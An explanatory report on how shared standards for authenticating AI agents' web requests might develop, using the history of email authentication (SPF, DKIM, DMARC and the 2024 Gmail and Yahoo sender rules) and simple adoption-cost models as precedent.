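# How cross-platform standards for authenticating autonomous agents might emerge

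## What it means to authenticate an agent, and why one platform cannot do it alone

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions on online services, such as fetching pages, filling in forms or paying, with little or no step-by-step human control. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others now offer agents to the public. The shops, banks and publishers that receive requests from agents often cannot tell which agent sent a request, who runs it or whom it acts for, and no standard way to find out is in general use yet. In the 1970s, cryptographers worked out how to prove where a message came from, but getting thousands of independent and often competing companies to use the same method has been much harder.

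Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy her a pair of running shoes for less than $100. The agent requests a product page from a shop's website, reads the price and places an order. The woman is the user, the person the agent acts for. The operator is the company that runs the agent and could take responsibility for it. The site is the shop's service, which receives the agent's requests and determines how to handle them.

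### What the shop can see

Every request arrives from an IP address, the number the network uses to send the reply. A sender who wants the reply cannot easily fake the address, but it identifies a network connection, which many programs can share. An agent in a data centre may share its address with software unrelated to its operator. An agent running in the woman's browser sends requests from her home IP address, just as she does when she clicks.

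The request also carries a User-Agent string, a line of text that gives the calling program's name and version, but a programmer can set it to anything. In June 2026 the string named Chrome 78.6% of the time for bots (automated programs of every kind) and 68.3% of the time for people, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses data from the network company Cloudflare. Some of those bots do control a copy of Chrome, so the label can be accurate. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports cases where it was false. Programs trying out stolen passwords made 414,210 visits to one marketplace under an AI agent's name, while a genuine agent used the name of a desktop browser.

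The remaining evidence is the woman's account. If she has logged in, the shop knows little more than that whoever sent the request controls her account, because automated programs can use valid credentials too, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. The shop's records would look the same whether she chose the shoes herself, the agent misread her instructions or a thief's program had her password. Employers have the same problem. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' own credentials.

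Few agents offer verified evidence of who they are. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, a fraud prevention company, found no verified identity disclosure in 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate between July and September 2026. Most sites also do little to screen automated visitors. When the security company DataDome sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 sites, 65.3% let all ten through, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). Both companies sell products to address these problems, so their exact percentages warrant some caution.

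### How much traffic is automated

Published estimates of the automated share of web traffic range from about a third to 60%, mostly because they count different things. TechnologyChecker reports that bots made 35.49% of all requests crossing Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. Hello Partner (2026) gives a figure of 57.2% for June, but counts only requests for HTML, the text file at the core of each web page. Bots have a larger share of HTML requests because a crawler often fetches the HTML alone, while a person's browser also fetches dozens of images and scripts. Weiss (2026) gives both measures for the first quarter in *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, with bots accounting for 30.5% of all traffic and more than 50% of HTML requests. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear state in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of internet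 traffic is now non-human, but that is true only of HTML requests. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, has called sorting bots from people "a bit messy" (Tech Times, *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online*, 2026).

Other companies measure different sets of web traffic. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives 53% for 2025, but it counts traffic to the applications Imperva defends, where abuse concentrates. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* counts visits across more than 5,000 sites and reports 35%.

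Very little of this traffic comes from agents that shop for anyone. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) classified 9.8 million visitors whose browsers could run a page's scripts, and found that 44% were bots and 0.2% were agents. The sample comes from a few dozen customers of a bot-detection service, who probably signed up because they had a bot problem. Agent traffic is growing quickly, however. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agents sent 2.6 times as many requests to sites protected by HUMAN Security in October 2026 as in September, and that Meta and OpenAI accounted for 89% of them. Only 1.9% of those requests reached a checkout. Packer cites a Microsoft study in which 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout, which is compatible with the lower figure because one session contains many requests.

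### Four questions about one request

A shop that wants to identify an agent may need to know which software is calling, who operates it, whom it acts for, or whether it has permission to do what it requests. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The shop might establish that a well-known company operates the agent and still not know whether the customer asked it to buy shoes.

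Authentication means proving that a request comes from the party it names. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), a study of why secure versions of internet protocols spread slowly, also uses the term to mean that the receiver can check that nobody altered the message on the way. With agents, it can be unclear even which software is being identified. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet protocol standards, Flanagan (2026) distinguishes a piece of software from a particular running copy of it. Flanagan also asks what a site needs to know when an agent creates a second agent to do part of the job. An agent's behaviour is unreliable evidence of its identity, because the same prompt can lead it to act differently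 each time (*AI Identity*, 2026). Researchers also try to recognise agents by technical fingerprints, but these support only a guess and don't prove who is responsible.

Authorization means deciding whether a party may do what it asks. A shop can authenticate an agent and still refuse its order. It can also accept an order without learning the customer's name, as a cinema accepts a ticket. Flanagan warns that identifiers that follow a person from site to site would let those sites piece together private matters such as a medical condition or a job search.

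Delegation is a user's grant of limited authority to an agent, in a form that others can check. For example, a user might authorize an agent to buy one pair of running shoes for under $100. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes delegation from identity binding, which establishes only who acts on whose behalf. If the agent spends $180, the shop may know that the agent belongs to the user but have no way to know her limit.

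Accountability is the ability to trace an action to a party that can be corrected, excluded or made to pay. For the purchase of the $180 shoes, this requires a record of who operated the agent, what authority the woman gave it and how it used that authority.

### How public and private keys work

To make a digital signature, a party first generates a pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The signature is a value it makes with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check it.

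A small example of RSA, a method from 1977, shows the mechanism. The operator picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a public exponent, 3. It uses the primes to work out a private exponent, 7, chosen so that 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To sign the message "4", the operator raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The shop raises 16 to the public exponent, 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If someone changes the message to "5" on the way, the shop still gets 4 and the check fails. Real keys use products more than 600 digits long, and a forger would in practice have to recover the two primes from the product. Web Bot Auth, the IETF's draft method for automated clients to sign their web requests, relies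 on key pairs of this general kind.

The shop still has to know whose public key it holds. One answer is a chain of trust, which Ozment and Schechter describe for DNSSEC, the signed version of the directory that turns internet names into addresses. A program needs to trust only one key in advance, that of the directory's root. The root's operator signs the key for all names ending in .com, the .com operator signs the key for example.com, and the owner of example.com signs its own records. The program checks each signature in turn.

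A valid signature on the shoe order would show that someone with the operator's private key sent it. By itself, it would not show what the woman had authorised. It also would not prove that an AI model was involved, since an ordinary script can use the same key, as *Proof-of-Agentness* observes.

### Why agreement is slow to start

A single shop could issue its own keys to the operators it trusts. But if 50 operators each deal with 10,000 shops, they need 500,000 such private arrangements. Under a common standard, each operator publishes a key once and each shop installs the check once, for a total of 10,050 tasks. Private arrangements also weaken accountability, because an operator banned by one shop can continue at another unless both recognise it by the same name. Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of a little over 20% of the web, could spread a standard widely but could not cover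 the rest.

Whether a company joins depends on who else has. Let joining cost it c, let b be the private benefit it gets even if nobody else joins, and let each of n other adopters add a benefit v. The company joins when

b + vn > c,

that is, when n exceeds the critical mass

n∗ = (c − b) / v.

Suppose a group of companies exchange agents, and each has 1,000 potential partners. Joining costs $12,000 a year, the private benefit is $2,000, and each other adopter is worth $50. Critical mass is then (12,000 − 2,000) / 50 = 200, a fifth of the group. The first company to join loses $10,000 a year. If 150 others have joined, a member gets $9,500, which is less than it pays, so it would do better to leave. If all 1,000 have joined, each member comes out $40,000 ahead. The same companies, with the same costs, can therefore stay indefinitely at no adoption or at full adoption.

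Ozment and Schechter use a more general model, in which it can matter which parties have joined as well as how many. Their diagrams use a curve on which late adopters add less value than early ones. For a given benefit at full adoption, that curve lowers the critical mass but does not remove it.

The paper's most useful point for agents is that authentication carries an extra penalty when some operators do not sign their requests. An unsigned request naming a well-known operator is a forgery if that operator signs everything, but may be genuine if the operator has not adopted signing. A shop that cannot tell which operators sign must either accept unsigned requests, and lose most of the value of checking, or turn away honest operators that do not sign. If a company has N partners and loses w in business for each one it turns away, it joins and enforces only when b + vn > c + w(N − n). With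 w at $20, the critical mass in the example rises from 200 to about 429. The remedy is a trustworthy public statement of which parties sign. DMARC, the standard that lets a domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails authentication, does this for email.

Agent operators and sites also wait for each other to act first. Suppose signing costs an operator $60,000 a year and earns it $30 for each site that checks signatures, so signing pays only if more than 2,000 sites check. Checking costs a site $3,000 and earns it $500 for each operator that signs, so checking pays only if more than six operators sign. If nobody has started, neither group has a reason to. If five operators sign anyway, a site would spend $3,000 on checking to gain $2,500, so no site checks and the five operators lose their money. If seven sign, checking pays, and once more than 2,000 sites check, signing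 pays too. Covering the first-year signing costs of seven operators would take $420,000, while covering the checking costs of 2,001 sites would take about $6 million.

These numbers are invented, but HUMAN Security's figures are similarly lopsided, with two companies sending 89% of agent requests. If both companies sign their requests, sites might have enough reason to check signatures.

Some designs have no critical mass. *Overview of Economic Models* (Clayton, 2013) gives the example of SHIM6, a method for keeping connections alive when a company's internet provider fails. The company gained only if the distant machines it connected to also installed SHIM6, and their owners gained nothing by doing so. For those owners, b and v were both zero, so no number of other adopters would have given them a reason to install it.

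A free rider is a party that benefits from a shared effort without contributing to it. A shop is free riding if it uses other shops' reports to block abusive agents but never files any itself.

### Ways past the barrier

The remedies that Ozment and Schechter list each change a term in the inequality. A subsidy lowers c. In the one-group example, $4,000 a year towards the cost of joining cuts the critical mass from 200 to 120. Clayton reports that adoption jumped overnight when Sweden's domain registry charged less for names protected by DNSSEC. Bundling raises b by adding something the adopter wants for its own sake. An extra worth $5,000 cuts the critical mass to 100, and combining it with the subsidy cuts it to 20. Companies can also agree to join at the same time, though somebody has to recruit them and hold them to the agreement.

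If b alone exceeds c, the problem disappears. SSH, a secure way to send commands to a distant computer, spread this way. It replaced older commands with nearly identical ones, cost little, and gave an organisation almost the full benefit as soon as its own staff switched. The software also kept a record of which servers had authenticated themselves before, which showed when to expect proof. However, early benefits do not always lead to wider adoption. Organisations adopted IPsec, which can encrypt and authenticate any internet traffic, to connect their own staff securely, but this barely increased its use elsewhere.

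A mandate adds a penalty for not adopting a standard. The internet's forerunner changed its basic protocol on 1 January 1983 by requiring everyone to switch, but no authority today could order the whole internet to do so. A partial mandate tries to make enough parties adopt a standard that the rest will follow, but they may not. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure form of the web's protocol, and merchants complied. Yet in 2006 Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, when there were 40 million .com names. Browsers still tried the insecure version first, and few people noticed when the secure one was missing.

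HTTPS later became the norm. TinyFish, in a company newsletter, credits a supplier of free certificates, Chrome warnings about sites without them, and better search rankings for sites that used HTTPS, all within about four years. These measures made HTTPS cheaper to adopt and put sites without it at a disadvantage. Chrome then had about 54% of the browser market, so Google could create much of that disadvantage by changing its own product, without first getting thousands of site owners to agree.

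## Email authentication, 2003 to 2023: three protocols and two decades of partial adoption

Email is a close precedent for a shared standard for authenticating agents, because it also connects thousands of rival services that no single authority controls. Between 2003 and 2012, engineers and companies produced three protocols, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, that let a receiver check which domain sent a message. By 2023, 60.2% of the million most popular domains had an SPF record, but only 22.6% had a DMARC record.

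### How a forger uses someone else's address

An email carries two sender addresses. The sending server gives a return address in a command named MAIL FROM, and the message itself has a From line, which the recipient's mail program displays. SMTP, the 1982 protocol that moves mail between servers, lets a sender put any address in either place, and the two need not match. Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, sent their own Yahoo account a message with a From address at the US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and it reached the inbox without a warning.

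Suppose a bank owns the domain bank.example and emails a customer from alerts@bank.example. A forger wants to send the same customer a message that displays that address and links to a fake login page. The forger owns another domain, forger.example, and has carefully set up its mail.

### Two messages, three checks

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the IP address that the mail comes from. The bank publishes a line of text in the DNS, the internet's directory of names:

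v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/28 -all

The middle term authorises the sixteen addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.15, and "-all" means that every other address fails. An owner who is unsure of the list can write "~all" instead, a "soft fail" that marks other addresses as doubtful. The customer's mail provider takes the domain from the MAIL FROM command, looks up its SPF record and checks whether the record authorises the sending address. The bank's message gives bank.example and comes from 192.0.2.10, so it passes. The forger's message gives forger.example and comes from 203.0.113.5, which the forger's own SPF record lists, so it passes too, and the customer never looks at the domain that SPF checked.

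With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server digitally signs the body and some of the header lines with a private key. It attaches the signature, the name of the signing domain and a "selector" that identifies which of the domain's keys to use. The provider fetches the matching public key from the DNS and checks the signature. The bank's message passes, but the forger's signature is also valid, because the forger signs with a key for forger.example. The provider would learn little if the forger left the message unsigned, because DKIM gives it no way to know whether the bank signs all its mail.

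DMARC starts from the From line, the address the customer sees. The current text is Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, which came out in May 2026 as RFC 9989 (RFCs are the numbered series that holds the internet's standards). The provider looks for a policy record under the From domain. The bank's record, at _dmarc.bank.example, could be:

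v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example

A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that aligns with the From domain. Under strict alignment, the two domains must be identical. Under relaxed alignment, the default, they need only belong to the same organisation, so news.bank.example aligns with bank.example. The bank's message passes both checks for an aligned domain, though one would be enough. The forger's message passes both checks for forger.example but fails DMARC because that domain doesn't align with bank.example.

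The "p" term is the bank's policy for mail that fails. With "none", the bank expresses no preference about how providers handle the message. With "quarantine", it asks them to treat the message as suspicious, which usually puts it in the spam folder. With "reject", the bank treats any failure as a clear sign that someone has misused its name, and asks providers to refuse the message. RFC 9989 leaves the final decision to providers, and forbids them from rejecting a message solely because of a reject policy.

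The bank uses the last term in the record to request regular reports from providers on mail that used its name. These reports help it find servers and contractors it forgot to authenticate. Domain owners usually start with the policy "none" and may read reports for many months before they risk a stricter one.

All three protocols authenticate only the domain. DMARC does not verify the part of an address before the @ sign, so it can show that a bank sent a message but not which employee wrote it. An equivalent check for agents would show who operates an agent but not who is using it.

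### Sender ID and the collapse of MARID

Developers outside the IETF wrote the first SPF draft in 2003, according to dmarcian's *Brief history of email authentication*. In 2004 the IETF formed the MARID working group to agree on one kind of DNS record for authorising mail servers, and gave it until August. The leading candidate was Sender ID, which combined SPF's records with an algorithm from Microsoft. The algorithm searched a message's header for the address most likely responsible for sending it, and checked that address instead of the one in MAIL FROM.

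Microsoft had applied for patents in the United States, Europe and Asia that anyone implementing the combined specifications would probably infringe, as Sandbo disclosed in *Updated Microsoft's Statement about IPR* (2004). Microsoft offered a free licence, but it was non-transferable, and anyone who wanted to redistribute the technology had to contact Microsoft. These terms did not suit open-source software, whose users expect to modify a program and pass it on with the same rights. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004) also objected that contacting Microsoft would inform it of its competitors' plans. Apache refused to add Sender ID to SpamAssassin, its open-source spam filter.

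The group's co-chairs tried to separate the patented algorithm from the rest. Newton (2004), in *IETF MARID WG Co-Chair Judgment of Consensus on Last Call*, reported rough agreement that the group should not ignore the patent claims. Members also agreed that they could not describe the claims accurately because the application was not public. The IETF closed the group eleven days later.

The working group's leaders gave different weight to the patents. Internet News' *MARID Floats Sender ID Compromise* reported that Newton had told members their lack of consensus centred on rights in Microsoft's algorithm. In the closing message, *IETF MARID Working Group to Close*, Hardie (2004) put more weight on technical disputes over what the record should contain and how to check it, which had divided members from the start. Hardie wrote that licensing had made those disputes harder to settle on engineering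 grounds.

The IETF published SPF and Sender ID as experiments in 2006 and waited to see which one people used. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (Kucherawy, 2012) cites a Cisco survey of a million popular domains that found 395,659 SPF records and 5,291 in Sender ID's own format. Accuracy does not seem to explain the gap. The two methods reached the same verdict on more than 95% of about 150,000 messages in one test and on about 80% of billions of messages in another.

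SPF had a head start, with a growing base of users before the IETF took it up. It also had open-source software, while none of the 13 Sender ID products on one list was free and open source. The licence probably hurt Sender ID, but SPF might have won anyway.

Few SPF users then adopted even a small change to SPF itself. DNS experts insisted that SPF have its own type of DNS record instead of the general-purpose text record it already used. The specification allowed either type, so a domain could publish only the new type while a provider looked up only the old one. Both would comply with the standard, but the provider would not find the domain's record. Fewer than 2% of the domains that responded to the surveys published the new type, and almost no software looked for it.

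### Private agreements that became standards

DKIM had an easier start because its sponsors agreed on a single design before they went to the IETF. Yahoo's DomainKeys and Cisco's Identified Internet Mail both signed messages. In June 2005, the two companies announced that they were merging their designs and would offer the result royalty-free (Cisco, 2005). Microsoft, AOL, IBM and others helped write the merged version, which the IETF published in 2007.

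DMARC grew out of private arrangements. Criminals often impersonated the payment company PayPal, so PayPal arranged with Yahoo in 2007 and Google in 2008 for them to block false PayPal mail. At one point they blocked an average of 200,000 phishing messages a day, according to an executive quoted in Spam Resource's *Where did DMARC come from?* (2012). Each such arrangement required a sender and a mail provider to negotiate, whereas a sender can publish a DMARC record that gives any provider the same instructions.

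PayPal organised a larger group to write the specification, which the group released in January 2012. *DMARC announced ten years ago* (2022) lists its fifteen members, including the mail services of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL. Bank of America, Facebook and LinkedIn joined as senders, and several email security companies also took part. Because a few companies hosted so many of the world's personal mailboxes, the group could soon announce *In First Year, DMARC Protects 60 Percent of Global Consumer Mailboxes*. The figure is the group's own, and a protected mailbox could still receive forged mail from any domain without a DMARC record.

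Large providers began using DMARC without needing a formal standard. In 2014 the group stopped pursuing an IETF standard for DMARC and submitted it as an independent document instead, according to *History*, an account on the group's website. It was published in 2015 as RFC 7489, an informational document. DMARC reached the IETF's standards track in May 2026 with RFC 9989, fourteen years after its first release.

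### How many domains publish records

Researchers can measure SPF and DMARC adoption by looking up the DNS records of a long list of domains. They can't measure DKIM this way, because finding a domain's key requires a selector that appears only in mail the domain sends. In *Lazy Gatekeepers*, Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2023) scanned 12.8 million domains between January and May 2023 and compared the results with earlier surveys, most of which used Alexa or Tranco, two rankings of popular websites.

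| Year | Domains surveyed | With SPF record | With DMARC record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Alexa top million | 36.7% | 0.5% |
| 2015 | Alexa top million | 42.2% | 1.0% |
| 2018 | Alexa top million | 49.2% | 5.1% |
| 2022 | Alexa top million | 54.1% | 11.9% |
| 2023 | Tranco top million | 60.2% | 22.6% |
| 2023 | Tranco, 12.8 million | 56.5% | 13.6% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, the 2022 survey counted only valid SPF records, while the 2018 figure includes faulty ones. Without them, it falls to 44.9%. Adoption is also lower among less popular domains. A 2020 survey of 168 million domains found SPF records on 25%.

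All these scans predate the rules that Gmail and Yahoo imposed on bulk senders in 2024. Adoption was much faster where a government ordered it. A US directive raised DMARC use among federal agencies from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

An SPF record gives little protection if it authorises too many IP addresses to send mail for the domain. Of the domains with SPF records in 2023, 34.7% authorised more than 100,000 addresses, although about a third authorised fewer than 20. Most of the long lists came from SPF's "include" term, which lets a domain adopt the list of a company that sends mail for it. If that company serves many customers from the same addresses, one customer may be able to forge another's domain and pass SPF. Czybik and colleagues showed in a case study that such lists make forgery easier, and they found 39 domains that explicitly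 authorised every IPv4 address.

Another 2.9% of SPF records contained errors, some of them copied from bad advice. SPF limits a record to ten DNS lookups, but the hosting company Bluehost recommended a record that needed fourteen, and 68,347 domains used it. The researchers sent 111,951 emails to operators of domains with faulty records. Two weeks later, the number of faults had fallen by 3.3%.

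### Strict policies and checks by receivers

In *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) studied the policies domain owners published and how mail providers acted on them. In January 2018, 50,619 of the million most popular domains had a valid DMARC record. Of these, 78% had the policy "none", 10% "quarantine" and 12% "reject", so only 0.6% of the million domains used "reject". DMARC was more common among the most popular domains, with records on 41% of the top thousand, but many large companies still had no protection.

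Hu and Wang then tested 35 popular email services. Sixteen checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC; fifteen checked SPF and sometimes DKIM but ignored DMARC; and four checked nothing. They opened an account at each service and sent it 1,500 forged messages. They forged 30 domains: ten without authentication records, ten with lenient policies and ten with strict ones. Most of the messages had harmless content, so that the services would react mainly to the forgery.

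Thirty-four of the 35 services put at least one forged message in the inbox. Services that checked none of the three protocols delivered 94.2% of forged messages to the inbox, compared with 39.0% for those that checked all three and 39.3% for those that ignored DMARC. Because the last two rates hardly differ, Hu and Wang concluded that the DMARC check had a relatively minor effect.

The results for individual services suggest that checking DMARC had a larger effect than the average shows. When the forged domain had a strict policy, services that checked DMARC put about one message in eight in the inbox, compared with 28% at services that ignored it. When the forged domain had no records, the services that checked DMARC put more messages in the inbox than the others did, which cancelled out their advantage in the total. Gmail put 93% of messages in the inbox when the forged domain had no records,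 66% when it had a lenient policy and none when it had a strict one.

So DMARC worked when a domain owner asked for rejection and the provider complied. In early 2018 few owners had asked for this, and six of the sixteen services that checked DMARC still delivered some of the mail that owners with strict policies had asked them to refuse.

Only nine of the 35 services displayed any warning on the forged mail they delivered. Hu and Wang tested whether warnings help by sending a fake phishing message to 488 people. Among those who opened it, 48.9% of people shown no warning clicked the link, compared with 37.2% of people shown one.

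### Why administrators held back

In a 2017 study, Hu, Peng and Wang asked the mail administrators of 4,000 popular domains why adoption was slow. Nine took part, so their answers show possible reasons but not how common those reasons are. Of the eight whose practices the researchers could verify, seven checked incoming mail with all three protocols, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records.

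That imbalance arises because checking incoming mail protects an administrator's own users, while publishing a record mostly protects other people's. One university administrator said, "I am not motivated to set up SPF", but wanted the people who wrote to the university's users to set it up. Domains without records faced no penalty, since providers generally accepted their mail. Another administrator was waiting for more of the industry to join, which is the critical mass problem that Ozment and Schechter had described. Banks and social networks had a stronger reason to publish, because forgers often used their names.

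A strict policy could also block legitimate mail. In a large university, departments may hire outside companies to send newsletters without telling the central computing staff. If the university then publishes a "reject" policy, mail providers may refuse those newsletters. Providers also had a reason to be lenient. One administrator said retrieving a message from the spam folder was sometimes easier than asking its sender to fix a faulty record.

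Agent operators could face the same choice. A company that says it signs all its agents' requests, but overlooks one product, would be asking sites to block that product's customers.

### Forwarders and mailing lists

Some legitimate mail fails authentication because it reaches the recipient indirectly. Suppose the bank's customer uses a university alumni address that forwards everything to a personal mailbox. The forwarded message arrives from the university's server, which is not in the bank's SPF record, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature usually survives, and DMARC needs only one aligned pass. For this reason, RFC 9989 requires domains with a reject policy to sign their mail with DKIM rather than rely on SPF alone.

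Mailing lists break both checks. A list receives a message from one member and sends it on to the others from its own server. If it keeps the author's MAIL FROM address, SPF fails. If it substitutes its own address, SPF passes for the list's domain, which does not align with the author's. Most lists also add an unsubscribe footer, and changing the text invalidates the author's DKIM signature. The message then fails DMARC because neither check produces an aligned pass.

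This did limited damage while only banks and similar companies published strict policies, since few people post to mailing lists from a bank's domain. In April 2014 Yahoo published a "reject" policy for yahoo.com, the domain its customers used for personal email. When a Yahoo user posted to a list, providers that honoured the policy refused the copies sent to their own users. The list's software could then treat those recipients' addresses as dead and cancel those recipients' subscriptions.

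To pass DMARC, mailing list software now puts an address that the list controls in the From line. Some lists use their own address for every post, while others turn bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Herr and Levine describe these workarounds as far from ideal but firmly established. With either method, the From line no longer shows the author's real address, which DMARC was meant to protect.

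ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), which dates from 2019, is one attempt to fix the problem. Under ARC, a list or forwarder records the authentication results it saw when the message arrived, signs that record and attaches it. The final provider can then accept a message that fails its own checks if it trusts the list or forwarder. By May 2026, neither ARC nor any other such method was widely used.

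RFC 9989 now advises against reject policies for domains whose users may post to mailing lists, and tells providers to weigh other evidence before refusing a message. It predicts little change, because few providers take such precautions. A large company could impose the burden of its policy on list operators who had never agreed to it, and a written standard twelve years later could not reverse that.

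### What a pass proves

A spammer can register a domain, publish correct SPF and DMARC records and sign every message. If the From line shows that same domain, the domains align and the mail passes. RFC 9989 states that a pass implies nothing about the value of a message or the character of the domain's owner. DMARC also does not cover lookalike domains, such as one with a letter changed, or a false display name beside a genuine address.

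Kulawiec (2025), a critic of all three protocols, recalls in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al* that SPF's home page once promised to solve spam as a technical problem and that spammers soon became SPF's largest early adopters. Kulawiec gives no data for this. More recently, Cloudflare, which sells email security, reported that 89% of the unwanted messages it detected had passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC checks, according to eSecurity Planet's *To Fix DMARC Requires Angry Customers*. That count could include messages like the one from forger.example, which passed SPF and DKIM but would have failed DMARC, so it does not show how often DMARC itself let unwanted mail through.

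Authentication still gives an email provider a domain name to which it can attach a reputation. If authenticated mail from one domain keeps drawing complaints, the provider can block that domain without blocking others that share its IP addresses. When it judges a domain's reputation, it can also ignore mail that fails authentication, since the domain's owner may not have sent it. A new domain, however, has no reputation yet. A shop that receives a correctly signed request from an unknown agent operator would likewise need other evidence before deciding whether to trust the agent.

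## The Gmail and Yahoo sender rules, and why mandates moved email

In October 2023, Google announced that anyone sending bulk mail to Gmail users would have to authenticate it, and Yahoo backed the change. For most of email's history, providers had accepted unauthenticated mail, so a company that published no authentication records lost little. Google began enforcing its rules in February 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar ones for Outlook.com in May 2025.

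### What a bulk sender has to do

*New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) defined bulk senders as those that send more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in one day. Yahoo's definition is less exact. According to Mailgun, which sells email delivery services, Yahoo product director Marcel Becker has advised any organisation that regularly sends mass mail to consider itself a bulk sender.

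Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a retailer that emails 20,000 Gmail users a day must send messages that pass both SPF and DKIM, and the domain in the From line must align with at least one of them. This is stricter than DMARC, which requires only one aligned pass. The retailer must also publish a DMARC record, though its policy can be "none". Its marketing messages need a one-click unsubscribe link, and it must act on each unsubscribe request within two days.

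Under the last rule, the retailer should keep user spam reports below 0.1% of its messages and never let them reach 0.3%, which would be 60 reports on a day when it sends 20,000 messages. Authentication lets Google attribute these reports to a domain, but it would not stop spammers on its own, because they can authenticate their mail too.

Google introduced the penalties in stages. From February 2024 it returned temporary errors on a small portion of the mail that broke its rules. A server that gets a temporary error normally keeps the message and tries again later, so the sender learns of the fault without losing the mail. Each error code identifies the problem. Code 4.7.27, for example, means that Gmail has slowed the sender's mail because SPF did not pass. Google planned to start rejecting some of this mail in April 2024, according to a Google notice quoted in TechRadar's *Gmail is getting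 tough on spam*. The permanent code for the same SPF fault is 5.7.27, which tells the sender's server to stop trying to deliver the message. In November 2025 Google increased both temporary and permanent rejections.

Google has been more lenient about DMARC records and put off enforcing that requirement until at least June 2024. The FAQ's penalty table lists only the loss of delivery support for a missing record, although its list of error codes also includes a temporary error for this.

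Since 5 May 2025, Microsoft has required domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com accounts to comply with SPF, DKIM and DMARC, according to its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*. Mail that fails goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may start rejecting it if the sender does not fix the problem.

Both companies apply their rules only to mail sent to personal accounts. Google exempts mail to Workspace, its paid service for organisations. But the records a sender publishes to satisfy Gmail are in the DNS, where every other provider can use them.

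### Why one large receiver can be enough

In Ozment and Schechter's model, a sender adopts when b + vn > c, and for many senders the private benefit b was small. A provider that refuses unauthenticated mail adds a new term. Let R be the yearly value of a sender's mailings, and s the share of that value that comes from the provider's users. The sender now adopts when

b + vn + sR > c.

If no other sender has adopted, n is zero, and refusal is still enough to persuade this one when

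s > (c − b) / R.

Suppose the retailer earns $50,000 a year from its mailings, authentication costs it $5,000 and the private benefit is $1,000. The net cost is $4,000, so the threshold is 4,000 / 50,000, or 8%. If Gmail users account for 30% of the earnings, the retailer would lose $15,000 if Gmail refused its mail, so it authenticates whatever other senders do. It would lose only $500 if a provider whose users account for 1% did the same. The retailer would ignore that provider's demand, and the provider's users would not receive the retailer's mail. Nine providers of that size would have to act together to change the retailer's decision.

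These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a concentrated market can solve the critical-mass problem. Gmail has about 2.5 billion users, and the largest providers could agree on similar rules without first recruiting thousands of senders. Rejecting mail also hurts Google, because its users lose wanted messages from senders that have not complied. Google reduced this harm by starting with temporary errors, which gave senders time to fix their records before it rejected much of their mail.

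A large group of sites could put the same pressure on agent operators if it received enough of the requests they care about. The sites behind Cloudflare's network are an obvious candidate.

### What the rules changed

Google said in October 2024 that Gmail users were sent 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, that 265 billion fewer such messages arrived in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed best security practices. Forbes reported these figures, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats them.

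If the 65% and 265 billion figures cover the same period, Gmail received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages instead of about 408 billion. That is a large fall, averaging nearly a billion messages a day from January to early October. For comparison, Kumaran wrote in 2023 that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Some of the 265 billion messages probably still arrive, now with valid authentication, and they may be newsletters or spam, so the fall doesn't measure how much spam was removed.

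The figure for bulk senders is harder to interpret because it has no starting point. A 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% of senders to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

Unauthenticated mail was also falling before the new rules. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail, and Kumaran reported that the number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75%. Part of that drop may be due to Gmail rejecting such messages, since the figure measures mail received rather than mail sent.

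DNS records are better evidence that senders themselves changed. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. More than half a million were among the ten million most popular domains. Google did not plan to start rejecting mail until later, so the announcement and early warnings must have prompted many owners to act.

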